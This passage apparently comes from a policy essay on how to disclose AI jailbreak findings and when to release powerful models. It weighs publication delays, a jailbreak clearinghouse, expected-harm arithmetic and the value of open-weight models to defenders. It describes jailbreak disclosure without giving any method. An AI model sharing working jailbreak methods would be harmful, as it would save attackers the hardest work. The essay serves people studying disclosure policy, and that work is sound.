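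Published findings may also help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before companies have fixed it. FAR.AI removed operational details from its own public report, shared the full version with companies beforehand, and gives it to governments and established researchers only on request.

Even a report without details helps attackers somewhat. FAR.AI's ranking, for example, shows them which leading model is easiest to break. But they could learn much the same by trying each model for an afternoon, whereas customers and governments have few other ways to compare models. Publishing the ranking is therefore probably worthwhile. The case for publishing a working method is much weaker, because a method saves attackers the hardest part of the work.

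The waiting period before publication also matters. If a company needs 30 days to fix a jailbreak and researchers may publish after 90, attackers learn about a weakness that no longer exists. If the fix takes six months, attackers can use the published method for three months. A fixed deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but the public bears the risk if they miss it. For the most dangerous biological jailbreaks, it would be safer to publish only that a problem exists and how long the company has left it unfixed.

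Waiting doesn't help with an open-weight model, because its developer can't patch it. A clearinghouse would also hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security. Still, the present system leaves many findings with people who have no safe way to report them, and some of those people will publish or sell what they know.

### The case for broad access

The decision rule so far includes only harm. A release also helps people, so a developer should compare the added harm with the added benefit. Suppose releasing a model saves 1,000 security teams $10,000 each, for a total benefit of $10 million, and adds a 5% chance of a $100 million attack. The expected harm is $5 million, so the release is worthwhile. If the added chance is 20%, the expected harm is $20 million, and the release is not worthwhile.

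The benefits to defenders can be large. Once Mythos Preview had found the old flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers could fix it for every user who installed the update. Anthropic argues that if many available models can find a flaw, Fable 5 should be allowed to find it too, because attackers can discover it anyway and defenders need to know what to fix. The decision rule follows the same reasoning, since blocking a request does little to stop attackers who already have equal help but still hinders defenders.

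Restrictions can also leave the least protected people without defensive tools. Corsi and colleagues point out that limiting access to an AI system slows the spread of its defensive uses as well as its misuse. If only large companies get the best tools, attackers may turn to hospitals, schools and small businesses. Credits and grants help somewhat. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, but a school can't use credits given to a software project to inspect its own network.

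Open-weight models have benefits that even generous access to closed models can't fully replace. UK AISI notes that users can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's own, requires access to a model's parameters. Private use can also matter in an emergency, as it did for Hugging Face in July.

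These benefits strongly support releasing open-weight models whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere, but they are a weaker argument for releasing the weights of a model that is far ahead in cyberattacks or biology. A few months' delay does most defenders little harm if they can get verified access to a closed model in the meantime, and it gives them time to fix the flaws the new model can find. Defenders without verified access, however, must wait for tools that better-connected organizations already have.
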